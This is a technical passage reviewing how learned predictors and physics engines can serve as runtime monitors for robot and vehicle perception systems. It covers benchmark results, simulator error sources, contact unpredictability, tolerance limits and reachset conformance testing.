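The monitor uses NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network, to compress images from the gripper cameras into much smaller grids of numbers, which form the latent space. A second network, the predictor, combines these grids with 52 readings of the robot's own state and 41 motor and gripper commands to forecast the next grid, with a mean and a standard deviation for every number. The predictor has only about 570,000 parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the competing learned methods.

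Ward and colleagues trained the predictor only on successful runs. They used 83 runs for training and validation, and held back 14 successful and 9 failed ones. The monitor calculates two scores at each step, the average predicted standard deviation and the mean squared difference between the forecast grid and the observed one. It smooths each score over 50 steps and takes the highest value in the run. A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from half of the held-back successful runs, and the other half serve as test cases. The results are averages over 32 random splits:

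| Score | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Estimated probability of the latent state (logpZO) | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Similarity to known good states | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Error in reconstructing the input | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Distance from clusters of earlier data | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| Smoothness of movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |
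| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

The top three scores are clearly better than the rest, but the data are too limited to rank them reliably. There were only nine failed runs, so each counts for 11 percentage points, and the 3.8-point lead over logpZO amounts to about a third of one run. That lead is also smaller than the variation between splits. Predicted uncertainty raised a false alarm in about one in eight successful runs.

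The monitor detects departures from normal operation, including physically possible ones such as a cable slipping out of a gripper. In one failed run that Ward and colleagues examined, the uncertainty also rose during three aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It then climbed steeply while the robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in, before the robot dropped the cable. Such an early warning could be useful, and no rule about vanishing or overlapping objects would have provided it.

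The uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, because the scene again looked like a robot with empty grippers. A persistence check would require an explanation for the cable's absence.

### Tests with impossible events

To serve as a reference for physical constraints, a predictor must detect impossible events as well as unfamiliar ones. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA for this with matched pairs of possible and impossible videos, much as Smith and colleagues had tested ADEPT. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs. V-JEPA scored 98% on the simple computer-generated scenes of IntPhys, 66% on the larger simulated set GRASP, and 62% on the filmed scenes of InfLevel-lab.

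The results varied widely by property. On GRASP, Garrido and colleagues compared a smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks of the same kind:

| Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects need support | 98% | 58% |
| Unsupported objects fall | 75% | 55% |
| Objects do not vanish | 71% | 54% |
| Objects follow a continuous path | 65% | 55% |
| Objects do not change direction by themselves | 62% | 54% |

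V-JEPA had no significant advantage for solidity, collisions or constant color. A monitor for overlapping cars would depend on solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. They also chose the number of input frames that gave the best result for each property, so the GRASP figures reflect favourable settings.

Garrido and colleagues also compared individual IntPhys videos by their highest surprise, which is closer to a monitor's task. For vanishing objects, this peak averaged 0.61 (standard deviation 0.01) in impossible videos and 0.58 (standard deviation 0.024) in possible ones. If these values are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that catches 95% of the impossible videos would also flag between a quarter and a third of the possible ones. V-JEPA would therefore make a poor alarm despite its near-perfect score on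 pairs. Surprise also jumps when a new object enters the view, which happens constantly on a street. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues filtered out these jumps by repeating each forecast with different amounts of earlier video and keeping the lowest error.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder, with 1,416 photorealistic computer-generated videos that include moving cameras and longer occlusions. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes course. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a predictor can't improve its score by rating one movement as more surprising regardless of the setting.

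| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| People | no figure | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set figures are each system's best result over various settings, whereas the held-out set was run only once. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 answered 97 of 172 pairs correctly, and random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. People's lead is more striking because they had to judge each video on its own, which is harder.

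Cosmos-4B belongs to the same NVIDIA platform as the encoder in the cable monitor. Its chance-level score doesn't contradict the results of Ward and colleagues, because recognising unfamiliar robot movements is a different task from detecting that a solid object has vanished.

Bordes and colleagues consider the demand on short-term memory a notable reason for the low scores. V-JEPA learned from clips of at most three seconds, and a pedestrian may take longer than that to pass behind a parked van. By the time she should reappear, the clip may no longer include the frames in which she was visible.

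More recent work tests whether the networks contain information about physical possibility that is missing from their prediction error. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, to separate possible from impossible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that such probes reached only about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2, for video generators as well as for encoders such as V-JEPA 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found about 58% for a large V-JEPA 2, although a probe for four kinds of visual appearance reached 98%. Even a good probe would not show that a monitor based on prediction error would work, because the information can be present without affecting that error.

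*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a predictor retains a hidden object. The test removes the region where the object is hidden from the input, lets the predictor fill the gap, and compares the result with two versions of the scene, one with the object and one without. An engineer could run this test before relying on a predictor for object persistence.

### Impossible or merely unusual

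A useful monitor should react more strongly to a jumping object than to a harmless change of color. Ward and colleagues also tested their predictor in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. In separate sets of runs, they colored the block orange, colored it green, halved its friction, or removed friction. The predicted uncertainty was generally higher in all four cases, so an alarm would not have shown whether the color or the friction had changed.

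*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small predictor, LeWM, whose prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps to a random place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares LeWM's response to such jumps with its response to changes of color, and does the same for a new predictor, Fork-JEPA, which learns to compare the outcomes of different actions from the same starting point. A ratio of 1 means that a predictor responds equally to both changes:

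| Task | LeWM, jump relative to color change | Fork-JEPA, jump relative to color change |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| PushT | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Cube | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Training can therefore make a predictor respond more selectively to impossible motion. But in these tests the robot controlled the jumping object, and the predictor received the robot's commands. A car's monitor doesn't receive other vehicles' commands, so impossible motion may be harder to distinguish in traffic.

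### Plausible motion without correct physics

A predictor's own forecasts can also contain impossible scenes. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated networks that generate driving videos. Ten people rated the videos' physical plausibility from 1 to 10 and were told to lower the score when objects teleported or passed through one another. The best generator, DiST-4D, averaged 2.58. The rating also covers lighting and reflections, so it does not measure how often objects vanished or merged.

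Liang and colleagues also ran a standard 3D tracker on the generated videos, which is closer to what a monitor needs. Its accuracy score was between 6.9% and 15.3%, compared with an empirical maximum of 36.3%. The videos from OpenDWM received the highest rating for realism but the lowest tracking score. If a monitor ran a detector on forecast images like these, many of the differences from the reported scene state would come from errors in the forecast. Forecasts a tenth of a second ahead may be much better than long generated videos, but an engineer would have to test that.

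Motion can also look smooth and still be physically wrong. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, distinguish kinematic forecasts, which merely continue an object's position and speed, from dynamic ones, which account for mass, friction and contact. Their imagined kinematic-consistency error (iKCE) measures how far a forecast departs from simple continuation:

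iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the forecast state at step t, T is the number of steps, and kin(x̂ₜ) is the next state if the object keeps its current velocity. A predictor that always assumed constant velocity would score 0, so a low value does not mean the physics is right. Checking whether the value changes when the physics changes is more informative.

Schäfer and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a widely used predictor, on a simulated two-legged walker and then varied surface friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The walker's performance collapsed at low friction. A tenfold reduction in friction raised iKCE by about two-thirds in the simulator but caused no detectable change in DreamerV3's forecasts, even when the network had trained on the full range of friction.

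The evidence comes from only one walker and one family of predictors. Each forecast started from only five observations, covering an eighth of a second, which may have been too little to reveal how slippery the ground was. In the version trained on the full range, the difference between the simulator's response and the predictor's was not statistically clear. *VehDyn* (2026) provides some support from driving videos. The general video generator LTX-Video 2.5 had smaller errors in the vehicle's roll and yaw than the reference footage, but scored 0.54 against the footage's 0.85 on whether the vehicle's dynamics followed the right trend.

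These results are compatible with the Push-T experiment, in which uncertainty rose when friction changed. A predictor can detect that a movement is unfamiliar and still forecast it incorrectly. For example, a car that brakes from 15 m/s travels 11.5 metres in the first second on a dry road, where it slows at 7 m/s², but 14.5 metres on an icy road, where it slows at 1 m/s². On the icy road, a predictor that has learned only dry-road braking would differ from a correct scene state by 3 metres, and it would match the scene state if the perception system wrongly reported a normal stop.

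### Shared blind spots

A learned monitor may fail on the same scenes as the perception system it checks. The two may have been trained on the same recordings or share a backbone, the large pretrained network that turns images into internal features. Suppose neither was trained on many images of people in wheelchairs. If the detector misses a person in a wheelchair, the monitor's encoder may also represent that person so weakly that the forecast hardly depends on whether anyone is there. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor inherits unknown biases from its pretrained encoder.

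A monitor can also miss a violation because of how it combines its errors. If a distant pedestrian affects 4 of 1,000 numbers in the latent grid and their errors rise tenfold, the average error rises by less than 4%. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* therefore measures the error only in the region and period of the violation. This works in a test because the researcher knows where and when the violation occurs. A monitor would have to calculate the error separately for many regions, each of which could cause a false alarm.

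The cost of shared errors depends on a conditional probability:

P(undetected error) = P(perception error) × P(monitor misses it | perception error)

Suppose the perception system makes an error in 1% of scenes and the monitor misses 10% of the artificial errors in a test. If the monitor also misses 10% of the system's own errors, 0.1% of scenes contain an undetected error. If shared training makes it miss 60% of them, the figure is 0.6%.

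The predictor's errors only have to differ in part from the perception system's. Even in the second case, the monitor catches 40% of the errors, which is useful if the false-alarm rate is low and simpler checks would have missed them. Complete independence is unrealistic because some scenes are hard for any observer. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA and people tended to have difficulty with the same kinds of event behind a screen, although people do not share V-JEPA's training data.

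An engineer could measure how much sharing matters in a particular system by collecting the perception system's own errors on labelled recordings, fixing a false-alarm rate and counting how many errors the monitor misses, then repeating the test with a monitor that uses a different backbone and different training data. The engineer should also count how many of the errors persistence, overlap and speed rules already catch. With 100 errors, a difference between missing 60% and missing 45% would be about two standard errors, so a reliable comparison would probably need several hundred errors. Ward and colleagues did not make this comparison. Artificial errors cannot replace the system's own because they may not resemble those that occur where both networks perform poorly.

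### Checking the forecast before using it

If a forecast is itself impossible, a difference from the scene state is no evidence against the perception system. Barak Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, proposes checking a predictor's output against a physical envelope, a set of limits on what the system could do in the time available. He designed the check for robots that act on forecasts, but a monitor could use it to discard bad ones. It has four conditions:

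| Condition | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Flow consistency | a direct two-second forecast agrees with two successive one-second forecasts |
| Reachability | each forecast state is reachable from every earlier one in the time between them |
| Bounded growth | speed, acceleration and similar quantities stay within limits |
| Learned dynamics | each step agrees with a learned model of how the robot responds to its commands |

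For example, a car moving at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² will travel between 6 and 14 metres in the next second. A forecast of 18 metres therefore fails the reachability test, but a forecast of 13 metres passes, even though it is badly wrong if the car brakes.

The program divides each violation by its tolerance and takes the largest ratio as the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, it rejects the forecast and reports which condition caused the rejection, which provides some of the explanation that a learned predictor lacks. But if the limits come from recorded behaviour instead of known physical bounds, a rejection shows only that the forecast is unusual.

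The experiments used recorded Push-T data with six kinds of artificial fault, such as delayed movement or commands that did not match the motion. The last two columns come from a replay in which each method could block a proposed sequence of commands:

| Method | AUROC | Faulty proposals blocked | Normal proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error | 0.982 | 89.2% | 4.7% |
| Learned-dynamics residual | 0.972 | 87.1% | 2.5% |
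| Full check | 0.957 | 87.7% | 8.5% |
| Reachability and growth only | 0.592 | no figure | no figure |

The full check was less accurate than the plain prediction error and blocked almost twice as many normal proposals, so its advantage is the explanation it gives. Reachability and growth limits did little better than guessing, partly because two of the six faults changed only the commands, which no rule about motion could have detected. The monitored state also had just two numbers and left out the block's position.

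A car's monitor would have to rely mainly on these weaker conditions when checking other road users. It can read the commands sent to its own car's motors and brakes, but not another driver's pedal inputs, so it cannot test whether that driver's car is responding correctly.

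## Where physics engines depart from the real world

When a simulation disagrees with the reported scene state, either the perception system or the simulation may be wrong:

residual = perception error + model error.

The residual combines the physics engine's error with the perception system's error, and the monitor cannot separate the two. If the engine places a box 10 cm too far left, a correct perception report produces a 10 cm residual, while a report with the same error produces none. An engineer therefore needs to know how large the engine's error is likely to be, and whether more computing or better measurement would reduce it.

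### Sources of model error

| Source | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | the friction between a box and the floor | better measurement |
| Simplified shapes | a basket built from a few solid blocks | more computing, plus measurement of hidden sides |
| Contact approximations | a rubber ball treated as rigid | a different contact model |
| Time-stepping | a fall computed in steps of 1/60 second | more computing |
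| Missing forces | wind | adding the force and measuring it |
| Agents who decide for themselves | a pedestrian who stops at the kerb | neither |

A sliding box shows how much one unknown parameter can matter. On a level floor, friction slows the box by μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². A box that starts at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), whatever its mass. At 1 m/s, the results are:

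| Friction μ | Distance after 0.1 s | Stopping distance | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.0 cm | 25 cm | 0.51 s |
| 0.3 | 8.5 cm | 17 cm | 0.34 s |
| 0.4 | 8.0 cm | 13 cm | 0.25 s |

If the engineer knows only that the friction coefficient μ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the predicted resting place is uncertain by about 13 cm, and more computation cannot reduce that uncertainty. The predicted position one frame ahead is uncertain by only 1 cm, so the engine can be a good reference for the next frame even though it is a poor one for the final position.

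Bounciness has a similar effect. A ball dropped from 1 metre rebounds to 49 cm if it keeps 70% of its speed at impact, and to 64 cm if it keeps 80%. A scene state doesn't include bounciness, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. A robot arm can try this on a box, but a car cannot use this test on other traffic.

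Physics engines simplify shapes partly to save computing time, and an engine can match a shape more closely by using more and smaller pieces. But smaller pieces help only where a sensor has measured the surface. Modeling the unseen back of a carton, for example, requires another viewpoint or a stored 3D model.

Contact approximations are harder to remove. Real bodies deform slightly when they touch, and engines approximate this with simpler rules. NVIDIA's PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within one time step, whereas MuJoCo, which is popular in robotics research, lets them overlap briefly and separates them over several steps. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and simulators, MuJoCo let a simulated humanoid robot sink tens of millimetres into the floor in a drop test. The survey also explains that Bullet, PhysX and related engines simplify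 the friction law in a way that makes friction stronger in some directions than in others. In the crudest version, an engine limits friction separately along two axes, so diagonal friction can reach √2 times its proper value. A box sliding diagonally at an initial 1 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, would then stop after 12 cm instead of 17 cm.

*ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that ODE, Bullet and PhysX began mainly as tools for animation and games, where motion has to look plausible. Extra computing only solves an engine's approximate equations more precisely. To remove the error caused by the approximation, an engineer needs different equations, which may take longer to solve.

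Time-stepping error shrinks with shorter steps, which require more computing. A common method updates a falling object's speed at the start of each step and then moves it at that speed for the whole step. After a time t, the object is ½gtΔt too low, where Δt is the length of a step. For a fall of 0.3 seconds, that is 2.5 cm with 60 steps per second and 6 mm with 240. Steps that are much too long can cause worse errors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes an older comparison of engines, which found that beyond their stable step size, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model" in which an object can no longer be held.

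An engine may also leave out a force. Many simulations ignore air resistance, which is harmless for a brick, but at 5 m/s the drag on a table-tennis ball is about a third of its weight. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) states that PhysX omits Coriolis forces, which affect linked parts that rotate quickly, but it doesn't specify a version, and later ones may differ. An engineer can add a known force to the equations, but simulating a gust of wind also requires measuring it at the right place and time, which a vehicle can rarely do.

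People and animals are different because their movements depend on decisions. A pedestrian walking towards a kerb at 1.5 m/s may stop or continue, and her position two seconds later can differ by up to 3 metres depending on which she does. Even a perfect engine with perfect measurements of her body would need her choice as an input to predict where she will be.

### Why contact is the hard part

In free flight, errors grow slowly. If the engine starts a thrown ball 1 mm from its true position and 1 cm/s too fast, its prediction is off by about 6 mm after half a second and 11 mm after one second. Gravity accelerates the real and simulated balls equally, so it does not amplify the difference.

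An impact can amplify it considerably. Suppose a ball with a radius of 2 cm bounces back and forth between two round posts with a radius of 3 cm, and its centre travels 30 cm between impacts. If it hits a post at a distance δ from dead centre, the surface there is tilted by about δ/R, where R = 5 cm is the sum of the two radii. The ball's direction changes by twice that angle, so at the next post its distance from dead centre is

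δ(1 + 2 × 30/5) = 13δ.

The direction error also carries over from one impact to the next, so the offset grows slightly faster. An offset of 0.1 mm at the first impact becomes 1.3 mm at the second and 1.8 cm at the third, and the ball then misses the fourth. The error grows exponentially because each impact multiplies it. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately would extend the reliable forecast by less than one impact.

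Contact can also turn a small difference into a different kind of outcome. A cube that lands almost balanced on one edge may fall to either side, depending on a fraction of a degree of tilt. When several surfaces are meant to meet at the same instant, they may touch at slightly different times, and *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes the resulting brief motion as unpredictable at each repetition.

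Some contacts are less predictable than others. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) shows three different pushes of an object across a table, each repeated 100 times. The outcomes converged for one push, spread out for another, and split into separate groups for the third. A monitor that used the same margin for all three would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

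### Impossible states inside the engine

Contact errors can make the engine produce an impossible scene. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates simulated robot tasks in which an object shot out of its container after the robot had placed it correctly. In one run, a can resting in a basket accelerated from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one 4-millisecond step, although the robot was not touching it.

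The cause was a false contact. Across 99 such events with the can, PhysX typically registered an overlap of about 21 mm between the can and the thin basket wall. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart. A fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 made its distance calculation unreliable for very small triangles. The engine then removed the false overlap at once by throwing the can out. With the smaller threshold in version 5.4.0, the number of scripted demonstrations with such an event fell from 18 to 1.

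In a test without a robot, the can started at 300 resting positions in the basket. It was thrown out from 91% of them in PhysX and from 5% in MuJoCo at its default settings. All the positions were close to one that had already caused trouble, so 91% is not a general failure rate. But a monitor running a settling test on this scene would probably reject a correct report. Having the engine make more passes over the contact equations in each step did not help; the can left the basket almost twice as fast.

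A monitor can catch some of these failures by checking the simulation before using it. For example, an object would have to fall about 25 metres to reach 22 m/s, and a can in a basket has not fallen that far. Zhou and colleagues make a similar comparison, flagging an object only if its speed is more than 1.5 times what its drop in height would explain. A monitor could discard runs that fail this check, much as it can discard an unreachable forecast from a learned predictor.

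Researchers have found that PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly when bodies are touching. The restored simulation drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres, which matters for any monitor that repeatedly saves, copies or resets its simulated scene.

### Tossed cubes

For real impacts, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the measured state of the real cube and adjusted friction, stiffness and damping until each engine matched the recordings as closely as possible. The errors that remained, averaged over the whole motion, were:

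| Engine | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The engines reproduced most of the motion well, and Acosta and colleagues consider them suitable for designing and checking robot controllers. But the rotation errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. Occasionally a simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and settled on a different face. A monitor would then compute a residual of 90 degrees or more even though the perception system's report was correct. Shorter time steps did not improve any engine's predictions, which suggests that the remaining error came from the contact models or from small differences in the starting state.

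A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the values that best fit the tosses ranged from 0.10 in Drake to 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need its own value to make up for effects its contact model leaves out. If so, a value fitted to tosses may be wrong for other motions. By the formula for the sliding box, Drake's value implies a stopping distance of 51 cm at 1 m/s, and Bullet's implies 14 cm. An engineer should therefore calibrate an engine on the kind of motion the monitor will check, and should not reuse the result in another engine.

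### The same push, 2,000 times

Calibration cannot remove differences between repetitions of the same experiment. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) measured these differences in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*. Their robot pushed a square steel block 15 cm in a straight line, 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. The robot's position was accurate to 0.1 mm and the block's tracked position to 0.5 mm, yet the block's final position varied by 3 to 12 mm (one standard deviation).

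They also measured friction directly by dragging the block across each surface. Friction varied from place to place and fell with wear, by 22% on the plastic Delrin after 100 scans. On rubbery polyurethane, it differed by a factor of about 1.5 between directions and rose steeply with speed. Even a carefully measured single value of μ is therefore an average over changing conditions.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, later showed that much of the apparent randomness had a cause. After each push, the robot dragged the block back towards the centre, but the block did not always end up facing the same way. Because friction depended on direction, pushes that were identical relative to the block were not identical relative to the surface. The table compares the spread in the block's movement, measured along the axis on which it moved farther, before and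 after they allowed for its starting orientation. The last column gives the distance between the average final position that Yu and colleagues measured and the prediction of a 1992 pushing model, a set of equations simpler than a physics engine:

| Surface | Spread | Spread after allowing for orientation | Error of the 1992 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 47 mm |
| ABS plastic | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 31 mm |
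| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 13 mm |

Pushes on Delrin were the most repeatable, but the model predicted them worst. Nearly all of its error on Delrin was systematic, so an engineer could remove most of it by calibrating the model with recorded pushes. On plywood, the average error was smaller than the spread, so correcting it would have improved individual predictions only modestly.

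Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining spread to wear and uneven surfaces. The remainder is small, but they knew the starting orientation of every push and had data from thousands of earlier pushes on the same board. A monitor without data on the direction of the wood grain or the state of the surface has to treat the full spread as random. Whether calibration can remove variation therefore depends on both the physics and what the monitor can measure during operation.

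Simulating friction as a random quantity helps only partly. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) used this method to reproduce the average and approximate spread of the pushes on ABS, but its simulated outcomes formed a single bell curve, whereas the real ones fell into several clusters. A monitor using that curve could accept positions in the gaps between clusters, where the real block rarely stopped.

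### Current engines compared

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison because it measures each engine's error against the variation between real trials. The team recorded 20 trials of each task with motion-capture cameras, then simulated 14 tasks in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They entered measured values for properties such as mass and friction and left all other settings at their defaults.

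In the table below, 1 is the typical difference between one real trial and the average of all of them. An engine that scores below 1 is closer to the average than a typical real trial is:

| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.0 |
| Plastic wedges and pyramids falling onto a grooved base | 1.53 | 10.0 | 6.05 |
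| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Satin cloth flung through the air | 128 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Bending soft foam | 10.7 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

For sliding, the two best engines have little room to improve, because even a perfect engine, with a score of 0, would differ from any single real trial by about 1. For the bouncing ball, real trials differed much less from each other than from any simulation, so the large residual is mostly model error. Simulated impacts were also inaccurate in Newton's cradle, the row of hanging metal balls that pass on an impact. The real cradle passed on about 93% of the momentum, but the cradles simulated in Isaac Sim and Newton passed on only about a fifth to a quarter, and Genesis produced no valid result.

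No engine was best at every task, and the ranking changed even between similar tasks. Wang and colleagues did not tune the engines to each task, so some of these gaps would shrink with calibration. Their results show what an engineer can expect from careful measurement and default settings, which is probably close to how a monitor would use an engine on unfamiliar objects.

### Predictions that survive a crude engine

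Some predictions hold across all these engines because they hardly depend on the uncertain parts of the model:

| Prediction | What it depends on | Reliable with a crude engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies do not pass through each other | shapes and positions | yes, apart from overlaps of a few centimetres |
| An unsupported mug falls about 5 cm in 0.1 s | gravity | yes |
| A dropped ball does not rebound above its starting height | energy | yes |
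| A box sliding at 1 m/s stops within 25 cm | a lower limit of 0.2 on friction | yes, if the limit is right |
| The exact place where the box stops | the exact friction | only to within several centimetres |
| The face on which a tossed cube lands | the details of each impact | no |
| The exact resting place after a tumble | the details of each impact | no |

The rule about solid bodies is the safest, because it involves no contact forces. The rule about falling is nearly as safe, because mass, friction and bounciness make no difference until the object lands, and air resistance matters only for very light objects. The limits on the ball and the box hold because they are based on the worst plausible case instead of a best guess.

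After an object tumbles, a physics engine can at most indicate a region where it may have come to rest and the ways it could be lying, but this is enough to rule out some reports. A cube may land on any of its six faces, but a report that it is resting on one corner in the middle of an empty floor is almost certainly wrong.

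## How much tolerance a check needs and what the tolerance hides

A monitor that compares the scene state with a physics engine's prediction has to accept some disagreement, because even a correct scene state rarely matches the prediction exactly. The tolerance is the largest disagreement the monitor accepts. Raising a tolerance that is too small prevents false alarms, but it also hides every perception error small enough to fall within the new limit.

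When the prediction starts from an earlier report, the residual has three parts. Let s₀ be the earlier report and g₀ the true state at that time, let s and g be the reported and true states now, and let f give the engine's prediction from any starting state. Then

s − f(s₀) = (s − g) + (g − f(g₀)) + (f(g₀) − f(s₀)).

The difference s − g is the perception error in the new report. The difference g − f(g₀) is the model error, the amount by which the engine would be wrong even if it started from the true state. The difference f(g₀) − f(s₀) is the error in the earlier report after the engine has carried it forward. The monitor can compute only the sum of the three.

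### The smallest error a check is certain to catch

Let ε now stand for the largest possible difference between a correct report and the reference. The tolerance must be at least ε, or some correct reports will cause false alarms.

Suppose the engineer sets the tolerance to exactly ε, and a perception error then moves a report by a distance d from where a correct report would have put the object. The correct report could have been up to ε from the reference on either side, so the false one is at least d − ε from it. An alarm is certain only if d − ε > ε, which means

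d > 2ε.

For example, suppose ε is 0.5 metres and the engine predicts a car 10 metres ahead. The monitor accepts any reported distance between 9.5 and 10.5 metres. If the correct distance is 9.5 metres, the perception system can overestimate it by a full metre without triggering an alarm, but if the correct distance is 10.5 metres, an overestimate of one centimetre triggers one. Whether the monitor catches an error smaller than 2ε therefore depends on the correct distance. If correct distances are spread evenly over the accepted range, the monitor catches an error of 0.5 metres half the time and one of 0.25 metres a quarter of the time.

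Lowering the tolerance to ε/2 would guarantee that the monitor catches errors above 1.5ε, but some correct reports would cause alarms. To catch smaller errors without false alarms, an engineer has to reduce ε itself, with better sensors, a better engine or a shorter prediction.

### Longer predictions need wider tolerances

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s. The perception system reports its position to within 0.2 metres and its speed to within 0.5 m/s. The reference assumes that the car keeps its speed, but the driver may speed up or slow down by as much as 8 m/s². After t seconds, the starting error has grown to 0.2 + 0.5t metres and the model error to as much as 4t² metres:

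| Length of prediction | Error in the new report | Starting error carried forward | Model error | ε | Certain to catch errors above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.04 m | 0.49 m | 0.98 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 1.00 m | 1.65 m | 3.3 m |
| 1 s | 0.20 m | 0.70 m | 4.00 m | 4.90 m | 9.8 m |
| 2 s | 0.20 m | 1.20 m | 16.0 m | 17.4 m | 34.8 m |

For a prediction one frame ahead, nearly all of the tolerance ε comes from the perception system's inaccuracy, so a better physics engine would hardly reduce it. Most of ε comes from the driver's unknown decisions for a prediction one second ahead.

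A slow drift needs time to add up, so the shortest prediction is not always the best. If the reported position drifts from the true one at a steady speed, the monitor is certain to catch the drift only if it is faster than 2ε/t. This limit is 9.8 m/s for predictions of both 0.1 seconds and 1 second, and it is lowest, at about 6 m/s, for a prediction of about 0.3 seconds. Even with the best prediction time, the monitor can therefore miss a serious drift in a moving car's position.

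A lamp post is much easier to check. It does not move, so ε stays at 0.4 metres however long the prediction is, and a drift of only 0.1 m/s exceeds 2ε after eight seconds. Different kinds of object need different tolerances, because a single value wide enough for moving cars would hide errors in the positions of stationary objects that the monitor could easily have detected.

### Worst-case sets and conformance tests

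An engineer can compute a reachable set instead of putting the same margin around every prediction. The set contains every outcome the model can produce at a given time, for all allowed values of its uncertain quantities. The growing circle around a hidden pedestrian was a simple example. If the set contains everything the object could have done, a report that falls outside it by more than the report's stated accuracy must be false.

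This condition is called reachset conformance. If Yₖ is the set of possible outputs at time step k, it requires

Yₖ(real system) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

at every step and in every situation the model is meant to cover. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), the condition is both necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties over from a model to the real system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so engineers use measurements in its place. A conformance test asks whether all recorded real behaviour lies inside the model's set. A failed test shows that the set is too small, whereas a passed test shows only that it was large enough for the recordings.

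*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) models a car brake in this way. The model combines ordinary equations for pressure and torque with uncertain terms. A linear program found limits for these terms that kept the reachable set small but large enough to contain every recorded run. The eight runs came from a test bench on which the brake slowed a disc from the equivalent of 100 km/h. They included one with a wet disc, one with a corroded disc and several after braking at high temperatures.

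No single model without uncertain terms fitted all these conditions. When one such model was fitted to six of the runs together, its average squared error for torque was more than twice that of the worst model fitted to a single run. The set-based model used the same six runs, and its reachable sets also enclosed the two runs left out.

Two successes out of two are weak evidence, and the formal guarantee is weak too. If the engineer adjusts p parameters to n recorded runs, the expected chance that the set encloses a new run from the same conditions is at least

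1 − p/(n + 1).

With one adjustable limit for each of the brake model's six uncertain terms, six runs would guarantee only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues present the eight runs as a demonstration and note that a useful guarantee would need far more runs.

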